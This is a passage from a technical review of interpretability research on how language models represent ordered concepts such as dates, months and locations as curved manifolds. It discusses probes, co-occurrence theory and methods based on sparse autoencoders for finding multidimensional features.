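so it can bend through as many dimensions as the data support. The probe works with individual examples instead of averages, and it assumes that everything else in the activation simply adds to φ(z).

Modell tried the probe on Llama 2 7B with two datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. After filtering, one contained 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other contained 17,381 places in the United States. He fitted the probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. For release dates at layer 16, he took the five most predictable functions and rotated them to make them easier to interpret. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades, with held-out R² values between 0.34 and 0.44. After the same rotation, the 32 most predictable functions for places often singled out individual states.

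These R² values make the structure look much weaker than the usual centroid plots do, and they are probably a better guide to what can be read from a single activation. They measure how well the activations predict functions of the date, not how much of the variation in the activations the date explains. A low value may also mean that the model lacks the information. If Llama encodes only a rough publication date for an obscure novel, no method can recover the exact year from its activations.

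Modell also used the curve to steer the model. For 1,400 works, he added a multiple of φ(z) to the activation at the end of the title and measured how often the model completed a prompt about the release date with a year within two years of the target. The interventions worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. He describes this as "some success". The result suggests that the model uses the curve, at least in its earlier layers.

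The probe assumes that the release date is independent of everything else in the activation, which is doubtful for this dataset because musical styles, film genres and famous names all change over time. A direction that separates the 1950s from the 1980s might therefore track rock and roll rather than the date. Modell estimates that the probe might also need tens of thousands of labelled examples per concept for state-of-the-art models, unless the researcher first reduces the number of dimensions with PCA. Applying it to thousands of concepts would take much more work than drawing thousands of centroid plots.

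### Centroids and single tokens

Modell worked with individual examples, but most published plots show averages. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, warn that averages lying close to a line are necessary but not sufficient for individual tokens to do so. The tokens for one value might be widely scattered or split into several groups, and their average would not show it.

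Bassi and Tomar wanted to know whether the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku had counterparts elsewhere. They tested bracket depth, Python indentation, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. The models were Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each variable, they averaged the activations per value and counted the principal components needed to reach 90 per cent of the variance among the averages. They also trained linear probes on individual tokens. The ranges below cover the three models:

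| Variable | Components for 90% of centroid variance | Best held-out probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | 1 | accuracy 0.98–1.00 |
| Bracket depth | 1 | accuracy 0.53–0.57 |
| Table row | 1–4 | accuracy 0.75–0.82 |
| Indentation | 2–3 | accuracy 0.94–0.95 |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | R² 0.54–0.69 |

These results are useful because they include a failure. The averages for order of magnitude showed no clear progression, even though a linear probe could partly recover the variable. All five variables have a natural order, which should make them favourable cases, but only two gave a one-dimensional curve in every model. Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when the model can read the value from the token itself, as it often can with a bracket, rather than having to combine information from several positions. They consider this tentative because it rests on four tasks.

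The failure is compatible with the number helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the numbers from 0 to 99 individually, while Bassi and Tomar grouped numbers by order of magnitude. Averaging everything from 1,000 to 9,999 would erase any circle that tracks the last digit, so whether a concept shows a clear shape can depend on how it is labelled.

Bracket depth shows the danger of relying on averages. The first component explains more than 90 per cent of the variance among the averages for each depth, but that percentage alone can't distinguish a line or curve from one outlier and a clump. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 points in its own direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. If ten of the eleven averages were identical, the first component would explain all of the variance, even though there would be no order among the ten. The real averages do seem to contain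 some order, since Bassi and Tomar found SAE features that peak at particular depths. But the probe's accuracy was at least 99 per cent on its training tokens and little more than half on new ones, and Bassi and Tomar say to read the bracket results with this in mind.

As a further control, they replaced a token's component along the top three manifold directions with the same component from a token with a different value. The probe's accuracy fell at least 28 times as much as when they did this with three random directions. The effect was large even for order of magnitude, where they had found no coherent shape. So this control can confirm that a small subspace holds the information, but not that the information has a particular geometry there. It also doesn't test whether the replacement changes the model's output, since it only measures what a probe can read.

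### Hierarchies and arbitrary word groups

In their study of hierarchies, Park and colleagues used every noun and verb category in WordNet with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, so they could not have chosen the 957 categories for how the pictures looked. This is much closer to a systematic sample than a handful of calendar concepts. But random data can also produce the shapes they reported.

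Park and colleagues first transform the unembedding vectors by subtracting their mean and then rescaling and decorrelating them, which is called whitening. Ideally, a category's vector ℓ has the same positive dot product with every word in the category and a dot product of zero with every other word. They scale ℓ so that the positive value equals ‖ℓ‖². The shape of a set of categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, is then the polytope whose corners are their vectors. Besides making "animal" perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "bird", the theory predicts that a parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent, for example

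ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

In Gemma-2B, these cosines were close to zero across the noun hierarchy. Park and colleagues also calculated that adding the difference between "animal" and "plant" to the model's final activation raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The same addition changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06, though individual pairs varied, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

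In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such results are trivial in a space with thousands of dimensions. They ran the original code on five meaningless categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These also formed a simplex and appeared perpendicular in the plots. Animal categories gave the same results when the researchers replaced Gemma's trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

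Part of their explanation is that whitening pushes word vectors towards being perpendicular, and perpendicular word vectors satisfy the predictions for any hierarchy at all. Golechha and colleagues imagine six words, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length one. Let a, b and c form an invented category, "blegg", with a as the only member of a subcategory, "lant". Under Park and colleagues' scaling, the vector for "blegg" is the average (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for "lant" is a. Then

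ℓ(blegg) · (ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

although neither category means anything. (Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which would give 1 − 3 = −2. Their argument survives the correction.) Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular, but in so large a space the predictions would still hold approximately.

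In a reply to an earlier version of the critique, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described several new ones. In one, a randomly chosen category replaced the true parent, and the cosines moved far from zero. This is expected, because when two vectors of equal length are perpendicular, their difference has a cosine of about −0.71 with the one subtracted. High dimensionality alone therefore can't explain why a true parent gives a cosine near zero.

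The orthogonality could still be a result of nesting, as in the "blegg" example, because every word in the child category also belongs to the parent. The cosines stayed near zero even when Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors. They then estimated each category from its own random 70 per cent of words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine dropped to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. A drop of this size makes sense, because the expected cosine is about −0.24 for perpendicular word vectors and a child category half the size of its parent. The cosine doesn't drop with the real vectors because the animals in the sample resemble those left out. This is good evidence that the orthogonality partly reflects meaning.

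Golechha and colleagues also objected that joy and sadness looked perpendicular, when opposites should point in opposite directions. Park replied that their plot had never estimated a vector for joy. Using their word lists, he calculated a cosine of 0.22 between the two emotions, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy". The second cosine would be zero if sadness were a parent of joy, so this pair fails the hierarchy test, contrary to the claim that every pair of concepts passes it. But joy and sadness still don't point in opposite directions, so the worry about steering remains. In the discussion below *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the earlier version of the critique, its author called the new shuffling controls much better but was still concerned about steering.

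The evidence for the simplices is weaker. In the same discussion, a reader drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary and also obtained simplices, although their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. Finding a simplex is therefore almost no evidence of meaningful structure, though its size may be some evidence. Park replied that the contribution was to give category vectors a length, which makes the polytopes possible. He also acknowledged that the words are somewhat scattered in practice, whereas the theory predicts that they sit at the corners.

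The remaining regularity is broad but fairly weak. Categories have vectors that extend to held-out words, related categories have similar vectors, and a parent category's vector is roughly perpendicular to the differences below it in the hierarchy. The evidence covers only the model's final layer, the only one where the whitening step works.

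## Which concepts should be expected to have a curved shape?

A theory that predicted, without using the activations, which concepts form curves could reduce the problem of hand-picked examples. The most developed such theory starts from how often words appear near each other in text.

### From word counts to a circle

In ordinary text, "January" appears near "February" and "December" more often than near "August". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out what such patterns imply for the word vectors that word2vec and similar methods learn. Let P(i,j) be the probability of finding words i and j within the same short stretch of text, and let P(i) and P(j) be their separate probabilities. The normalised co-occurrence is

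M(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

The entry of M for a pair of words is 0 if they appear together only as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 if they appear together twice that often. Word2vec-style training produces vectors whose dot products approximate the entries of M, so the principal components of the vectors come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across words that multiplication by M only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and it gives the variance along that component.

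The central assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that M depends only on how far apart two words are on some underlying scale. As an invented example, suppose that each of the seven days of the week has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days next to it, 0.2 with days two steps away and 0.1 with days three steps away. The first row of the matrix is then 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, and each later row is the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

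Number the days j = 0 to 6 and take the pattern cos(2πkj/7), which goes through k full cycles in a week. When the matrix multiplies this pattern, the days d steps before and after day j have equal weights, and their values add up to

cos(2πk(j + d)/7) + cos(2πk(j − d)/7) = 2 cos(2πkd/7) · cos(2πkj/7)

The result is the original pattern times a constant, so the cosine is an eigenvector. The sine is another, with the same eigenvalue:

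λₖ = 1 + 2[0.5 cos(2πk/7) + 0.2 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7)]

For k = 0 the pattern is constant across the week, and subtracting the mean removes it. The other six patterns form three pairs:

| Cycles per week (k) | Eigenvalue of each pattern | Pair's share of centred variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 14% |

Plotting the cosine and sine for k = 1 against each other puts the days around a circle in their usual order. The pair for k = 2 puts them around a smaller circle in a separate plane, in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

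The 62 per cent depends on similarity falling with distance. If every pair of different days were equally similar, all six eigenvalues would be equal, each plane would hold a third of the variance, and PCA would not single out the calendar circle. If similarity instead rose with distance (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at distances 1 to 3), the largest circle would place the days in an order that begins Monday, Friday, Tuesday.

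Karkada and colleagues find that the similarity of real months decays roughly exponentially with the time between them. For a cycle with many evenly spaced values, their formula makes the variance of the nth circle proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ is the distance over which similarity decays. It follows that the first circle can never hold more than about 61 per cent of the variance (6/π²), however slow the decay. So even in the ideal case, the flat circle in the usual plots is only part of the shape. The real counts also depart from the exponential curve in the similarity of a word with itself. Karkada and colleagues point out that this shifts all the eigenvalues equally and leaves their order unchanged, but it does change the shares. In the weekday example, raising the self-similarity from 1 to 2 would reduce the first circle's share from 62 to 45 per cent. The theory is therefore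 more reliable about which shape appears than about how much variance it holds.

### Months, years, chords and stars

Karkada and colleagues built word vectors from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, and so did the 365 dates of the year once the researchers treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words. A span of years has a beginning and an end, so the theory predicts an open curve for it, with waves that don't complete a whole number of cycles. The vectors for 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curve except for kinks at the two world wars, where Wikipedia's heavy coverage breaks the symmetry. For the US states, which are unevenly spaced in two dimensions, the leading components varied slowly across the map.

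The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from a curved representation. The representation's components are waves, and a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so the probe can estimate the coordinate by summing them. Each additional wave makes the estimate more accurate.

In the most informative experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed the supposed cause of the circle by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance level. They then recomputed the vectors, using 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" appears near "December" and "beach" near "August", so the months' co-occurrence with such words still reflects their order in the year. As few as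 ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

This suggests that an ordered concept also has to affect many words before we should expect it to have a curved shape. In their model, the eigenvalues for a scale such as the time of year grow with the number of words the scale affects. An ordering that affects few words, such as the sequence of stations on a minor railway line, would have small eigenvalues, and a model with limited dimensions might not represent it.

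The evidence from language models is less direct. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B on short templates and found similar shapes for months, years and states. But for the states, they left out the largest component, which separated one-token names from two-token names. Years that share their last digits also had similar activations, because Gemma splits numbers into digits. Co-occurrence is evidently one of several influences. Context also matters, since "May" was out of place when the prompt was only the month's name, but moved towards the circle in later layers when the prompt identified it as a month. The removal experiment used word vectors, so it doesn't show that a transformer's circles would remain intact if its training text were changed.

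In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries. They first checked the months in a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. Calendar distance alone explained 87 per cent of the variation in month co-occurrence, and the predicted positions matched the word vectors with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

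They then studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Chord statistics stay roughly the same when every chord moves up or down by the same interval, or when an inversion swaps major and minor, and this symmetry explained 82 per cent of the co-occurrence structure. The theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords. The chord vectors matched this prediction with a cosine of 0.98 and reproduced the circle of fifths, where neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. In ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, the cosine was 0.91. The ChordBERT test is weaker because the researchers chose the layer where the predicted structure was strong and estimated the chord similarities from the activations.

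Objects in the night sky have the symmetry of rotation in three dimensions, so their representations should have components in groups of three, five and seven, known as spherical harmonics, instead of forming a plain sphere. Storan and colleagues found these groups in five of the seven language models they examined, one of which has 123 billion parameters. Word vectors from four astronomy books also matched the objects' true positions, but only roughly, with an average cosine of 0.55.

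Other researchers had already reported the month circle, the circle of fifths and the celestial sphere, so these results mostly explain known shapes, though they add details missing from earlier work. They don't yet show that the theory can find new shapes or rule them out.

### Distances between values

A curve can have the right order but the wrong spacing. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask when distances along a curve match distances between the values of a concept. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, and assume that for nearby values z and z′ the cosine similarity of the representations depends only on that distance d:

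cosine similarity = g(d²)

where g falls as d grows from zero. Two vectors of length one with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so for a small step the distance between representations is approximately d times √(−2g′(0)), where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Adding up small steps shows that the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the length of the same path through the concept.

In GPT-2-small, the years of the 20th century were almost perfectly in order along their curve (a rank correlation above 0.99), but the spacing was uneven. Modell and colleagues got a good match, with a correlation of 0.99, only after replacing each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the logarithm after the ordinary scale had failed, so the fit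 is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The uneven spacing also suggests that translation symmetry is only approximate for years, since under exact symmetry every one-year gap would be the same length. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the circular scale gave a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker.

The framework is of little use for a concept whose values have no plausible distance between them. Modell and colleagues name emotions as a difficult case. Their definition also covers features with a single value, such as whether a text mentions the Eiffel Tower. These features need only one direction and have no shape.

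### Why the curves ripple

A rough calculation illustrates the compromise that Gurnee and colleagues see in the character-count curve. It assumes that neighbouring counts from 1 to 150 must be at least δ apart and, for simplicity, treats the range as a closed loop. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction requires vectors of length only 0.7δ, but uses 150 dimensions. A single circle needs only two dimensions, but its radius must be about 24δ. Three circles of equal size in perpendicular planes, completing one, two and three turns over the range, use six dimensions and reduce the vector length to 11δ. The circles that complete two and three turns are the ripples in the curve.

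Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with 150 vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. The best five-dimensional approximation of these vectors forms a rippled loop. It also shows "ringing", where similarity becomes negative at moderate distances and then positive again. The researchers found this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku's representations of character counts. In a separate simulation, 100 points that attracted their neighbours and repelled all others settled into a similar curve.

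The claim that ripples are optimal assumes that the model must distinguish nearby values over a long range with few dimensions available. Character counts, dates and years plausibly meet this condition. The days of the week hardly meet it, because giving each day its own direction would take only seven dimensions.

### Correlated words under compression

Training could also produce such shapes by compressing correlated data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. In an autoencoder with only 200 dimensions, related words such as verbs, proper names and sports terms formed clusters. In one with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" on the December side. Overlap between related words helped because the presence of "December"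 is evidence for "Christmas". An earlier study of small networks, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), found that models tend to keep correlated features perpendicular and bring them close together only when there are too few dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of dimensions. As they added dimensions, the representations of the months became perpendicular to each other and their circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals kept their order for longer. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weak, but they returned when training used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

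This conflicts with the co-occurrence theory in an important case. In the word vectors that Karkada and colleagues analyse, the circle remains however many dimensions are available, because the training objective is to reproduce the co-occurrences. An autoencoder has to reproduce the individual words, and with enough dimensions it can do so without a circle. A language model's task partly resembles both, so it isn't obvious whether correlation-based shapes should fade in wider models. Comparing the month circle across models of increasing width would help answer this.

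Prieto and colleagues also identify shapes that don't depend on co-occurrence. They trained a network to say in which compass direction one US city lies from another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network's city vectors still contained a map, and a linear probe could read it with an R² of 0.98 for cities the probe had not seen. Averaging out everything except the map directions left the network 93 per cent accurate, while removing the map directions reduced accuracy to 22 per cent. The network learned coordinates because the task required them. Character counts probably belong in this group, since a model has to compute a count rather than read it as a word. The list of expected shapes should therefore include quantities that a model calculates with, even if they leave no trace in word statistics.

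### Names, facts, syntax and topics

Together, these theories predict curves for ordered, cyclic or spatial quantities that affect many words or that the model calculates with. Many things a model represents don't fit this description.

Proper names partly fit this pattern. Modell's probe showed that titles and place names carry information about dates and locations, and the celestial objects also have names and positions. But these dates and positions are attributes that many named things share. Modell's 29,503 works span 70 years, an average of more than 400 per year. Identifying one work takes about 15 bits, and the release year would supply about 6 of them if the works were spread evenly over the period. Other ordered attributes could supply more, but the representation still needs information that distinguishes two novels from the same year and country, and these theories give no reason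 to expect that information to form a curve.

Isolated facts are the clearest case where no curve should appear. If every pair of items in a set is equally similar, all the eigenvalues are equal, as in the weekday example with equal similarities. The items then form a simplex, much as random vectors do.

Much of syntax consists of choices between a few categories, such as singular or plural. When Karkada and colleagues add yes-or-no attributes to their mathematical model, each attribute adds one straight direction, perpendicular to the seasonal circle. Categories within categories produce branching arrangements, which Nava and Wyart also derive from co-occurrence. Nesting depth is an exception because it has an order, though the evidence from brackets is mixed.

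Abstract topics such as law, grief and monetary policy are harder to assess because no one knows how many independent scales the similarities between texts about them involve. Karkada and colleagues derive a limit on decoding error that falls as a probe uses more components, but it falls slowly when there are many scales. To halve the limit on squared error for a concept with D scales, a probe needs about 2ᴰ times as many components, which means twice as many for a date, four times for a location and about a thousand times for a topic with ten scales. A topic could therefore have a smooth geometry without having a compact, recognisable shape.

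People who rely on intuition may also overlook some ordered concepts. For example, Goodfire describes a subspace that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire", which few people would have listed as a continuous concept.

Names, facts and other items without an order probably make up most of the items a large model stores. A million named people can share one scale for birth years and one map for birthplaces, but each person also needs a separate representation. Prieto and colleagues offer a small-scale parallel. In their 800-dimensional autoencoder, a linear readout could recover only the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a non-linear one. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably fell below the threshold for recovery. These figures aren't counts of shapes, but they show that results from frequent words such as months may not carry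 over to rare ones. Even if most items are unordered, they may not account for most of the variance or behaviour, since a few shared scales may be active far more often than any single name.

None of these studies tests the theory on a representative sample of concepts. Researchers could run such a test by measuring, for thousands of word groups, how well distance on a simple scale explains co-occurrence, as Storan and colleagues did for the months of the year. They could then predict which groups will form curves in a language model before looking at its activations. The groups predicted not to form curves would matter most, because published tests have rarely included them.

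## What do searches find when no shape is specified in advance?

Researchers can search without a preset shape by dividing a model's activations into candidate parts and then working out what each part represents. The co-occurrence theory instead starts from a concept that someone has already named. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by sorting SAE features into groups. They found three recognisable shapes among about 500 groups in GPT-2-small, and two among about 2,000 in Mistral 7B. Later work gives good reasons to think that they missed some shapes, but doesn't show how many. A newer method, applied to a vision model, suggests that most concepts in it occupy more than one dimension, though this doesn't mean that they form curves.

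### Two scores for irreducibility

To distinguish a true two-dimensional feature from a pair of simpler ones that happen to share a plane, Engels and colleagues scored each plane on how close it came to being reducible. A plane is reducible if it splits into two parts that are either independent or never active together.

The separability index tests for independence:

S = minimum over all rotations of I(a; b)

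Here I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits one coordinate reveals about the other. If S is zero, some rotation makes the two coordinates independent, and the plane holds two separate features. To estimate S, the researchers tried 1,000 rotation angles and counted the points that fell in each cell of a 40-by-40 grid.

The mixture index tests for parts that are never active together:

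M = maximum over all lines of P(distance from the line < ε × typical distance from the line)

The typical distance is the root mean square over all points, and ε was 0.1. In effect, the test finds the narrow straight band across the plane that contains the most points. Suppose one direction represents poodles and another represents beagles. When the text is about poodles, the beagle coordinate is zero, so all the poodle points lie in one band and M is high. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

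For example, suppose the seven weekdays are equally common and lie exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon. At the angle where the two coordinates share the least information, they still share 1.95 bits, so S is 1.95. No band can hold more than two of the seven days, so M is 2/7, or 0.29. The synthetic features that Engels and colleagues judged likely to be separable had an S below 0.5 bits, and one they judged likely to be a mixture had an M of 0.64.

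However, neither score is specific to circles. Seven tight clusters placed at random in the plane could score about as well as the heptagon, because a point's horizontal position would usually identify its cluster and therefore its vertical position. Both scores measure how hard it is to split a plane into simpler features, so a good score doesn't show that the points have a meaningful order or a smooth outline.

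### Clusters of SAE features

Engels and colleagues searched for candidate planes by grouping similar SAE directions. Two directions can describe a circle, but almost every point then needs both, which increases the sparsity penalty. With a larger dictionary, an SAE can place many directions around the circle and use only a few for any one point. When the researchers trained an SAE with ten directions on artificial points from a single circle, the directions spread out in this way. Neighbouring directions around a circle are similar, so the grouping should bring together directions that belong to the same feature. On artificial data with two circles in separate planes, the procedure recovered both almost exactly.

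The researchers grouped about 25,000 SAE features from layer 7 of GPT-2-small into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's features alone, ignored tokens where none of those features was active, and plotted the leading principal components. They examined about 500 clusters by eye. The most interesting clusters contained features for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century.

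They also calculated S and M for all 1,000 clusters, averaging over up to four planes in each, and ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M). The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. If the scores were unrelated to interpretability, three given clusters would all rank in the top 28 only about once in 50,000 times, so the scores are informative. But the other 25 clusters in the top 28 had less obvious meanings. The highest-ranked clusters showed clear patterns by token, and two of them, for "such" and "B", also seemed to be partly organised by the token that came next. The ranking also depends on how the two scores are combined. Under a second formula, the weekdays came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

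Mistral 7B needed a different clustering method because its SAE had 65,536 features. The researchers linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This produced about 2,700 clusters, and they examined about 2,000. They found the weekdays and months again, but no other feature that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. Unexpectedly, the weekday circle included "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and the month circle included "winter" between December and January.

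Engels and colleagues offer four possible reasons for finding so few interpretable shapes:

- They may have failed to understand some of the high-scoring features.
- Most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions.
- The clustering may have been too weak to find some of them.
- There may not be many to find.

The 25 unexplained clusters near the top of the GPT-2 ranking could reflect a failure of interpretation. Testing one plane at a time also limited the search. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, twists through about six directions, so any single plane shows only part of it. These tests can also produce false positives. Seven unrelated words with mutually perpendicular directions form a simplex that is reducible in the full space, but some planes through it would show seven scattered points and score well.

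### Features that share a manifold

The strongest evidence so far concerns the clustering. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed set of features spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the same features are active at every point on it. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, and different features are seldom active together. In dilution, many overlapping features cover each stretch, so the SAE uses far more features than the manifold has dimensions. Shattering and dilution are both forms of "tiling", by analogy with the brain cells that each respond to one part of an animal's surroundings and together cover all of them.

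Grouping by direction can fail under any of these arrangements. The few directions an SAE uses to capture a manifold may be almost perpendicular. The theorem Bhalla and colleagues prove to guarantee capture requires, among other conditions, that the cosine between any two dictionary directions stay below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the dimension of the subspace. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. The Mistral search removed every link with a cosine below 0.5, so it would have separated the directions of a circle that met this condition.

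Tiling can cause the same problem. If an SAE covers a circle centred on zero with five evenly spaced directions, neighbouring directions have a cosine of only 0.31, and the Mistral search would again treat them as unrelated. With ten directions, the cosine rises to 0.81 and the circle stays in one cluster, so the search was best at finding features that the SAE had divided finely. An SAE may use many directions for common words such as weekdays and fewer for rarer concepts, which would bias the search towards the familiar examples.

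To see which arrangement occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features each. They took manifolds they had already identified from labelled prompts and added SAE features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which is the pattern for dilution. If an SAE had captured a circle, two features would have been enough. In the manifold for calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the final digit, and so were active at ten-year intervals, and others that carried information about the decade.

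The researchers also compared the SAEs with each other. Individual feature directions matched poorly, but the SAEs produced closely aligned coordinates for the points on a given manifold. This suggests that the shape comes from Llama's activations, while the division into features depends mostly on the SAE. This is another reason not to count concepts by counting SAE features.

### Grouping features by when they are active

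If features on the same manifold don't point in similar directions, the times at which they are active may still connect them. Bhalla and colleagues model these patterns with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The value sᵢ is +1 if feature i is active on a token and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often the feature is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct connection between features i and j after allowing for all the others. If it is zero, knowing the state of feature i doesn't help predict feature j once we know the state of every other feature. Two features with zero coupling can still be correlated, because each may be correlated with a third.

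The sign of a coupling depends on how the SAE represents the manifold. If seven features each stand for one weekday, they are almost never active together, so all 21 couplings should be strongly negative. If a few features jointly span the subspace, their couplings should be positive. The method therefore looks for sets of features with strong couplings of either sign. It then applies PCA to each set and keeps the sets whose activity occupies only a few dimensions.

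Bhalla and colleagues compared this measure with four alternatives, using the top three features for each of three known manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature). The Ising couplings and the probability that one feature is active given another separated the manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. This supports their criticism of clustering by direction, although the test was small, with only nine hand-selected features.

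They then applied the method without labels to an SAE with 32,768 features, which has about 537 million pairs of features. It recovered temperature, colour and political bias as separate groups. It also found a manifold they had not previously identified, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This result is promising because few people would have thought to write a template for that concept. But counting the manifolds would require the total number of groups the method returned and the share of them with a coherent arrangement, not just a few displayed examples. Three of the four examples are also weak evidence of how common manifolds are, because the researchers had already studied those concepts.

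The method also works least well under dilution, when a group mixes positive and negative couplings and its boundaries become unclear. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs are usually in this condition. They call recovery after training "unreliable" and regard it as a workaround. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports little success with similar coupling methods on vision models. In its simulations, grouping by partial correlation recovered 65 per cent of the variance of an average feature when features occurred independently, and 59 per cent when some tended to occur together. Another grouping method fell from 60 to 41 per cent. Real concepts often occur together, so correlated data is probably the fairer test.

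### Mixtures and sums of subspaces

Another approach treats subspaces as the basic units from the start. Statisticians have long done this with subspace clustering. One version describes each data point as a combination of a few others, links the points that help describe each other, and divides the resulting network into groups, each of which should lie in its own subspace. These methods assign each point to exactly one subspace, which Bhalla and colleagues explain is a problem for language models. The activation for "Monday" in a French news report may encode a weekday, a language and a genre at once, so no single group is correct.

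A mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which Shafran and colleagues adapted for interpretability in 2026, similarly assumes that every activation comes from one of a set of flat clouds, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. The weights it assigns to the clouds sum to one and give the probability that the activation came from each, so weight on several clouds doesn't mean that several concepts are present.

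If activations are sums of several features, a mixture model needs a separate component for each combination of features. With 1,000 possible features and four active at a time, there are about 41 billion combinations. An MFA that Bhalla and colleagues trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B explained about 55 per cent of the variance, compared with roughly 85 per cent for most of their SAEs.

SMixAE, a mixture of autoencoders that Francel introduced in 2026, also uses multidimensional units, but sets negative coordinates to zero. A unit with two perpendicular axes therefore covers only a quarter of a plane, and one with three covers only an eighth of a three-dimensional space. A circle centred on zero doesn't fit inside one unit, even if the unit has enough dimensions.

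Fel and colleagues tested these methods on artificial activations, each the sum of points from a few known shapes, such as lines, circles and spheres. They matched each shape to the unit whose activity best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that unit reconstructed. They also modified MFA and SMixAE to suit sums of features. In MFA, they added the contributions of several subspaces instead of averaging them, and in SMixAE, they allowed negative coordinates and kept only the most active units.

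| Method | R² per feature, original | R² per feature, modified |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| SAE | 0.53 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | – |

The best possible score was 0.99. The artificial data followed the same assumptions as the block-sparse method, so that method's high score is unsurprising. The gains from the modifications are more informative. They suggest that MFA's main weakness on this task was how it handled combinations, since its subspaces became much more useful once their contributions could be added. These scores don't measure how many multidimensional features a language model contains.

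### Blocks instead of directions

A block-sparse featurizer replaces the single directions of an SAE with small groups of directions, called blocks. It reconstructs an activation as

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

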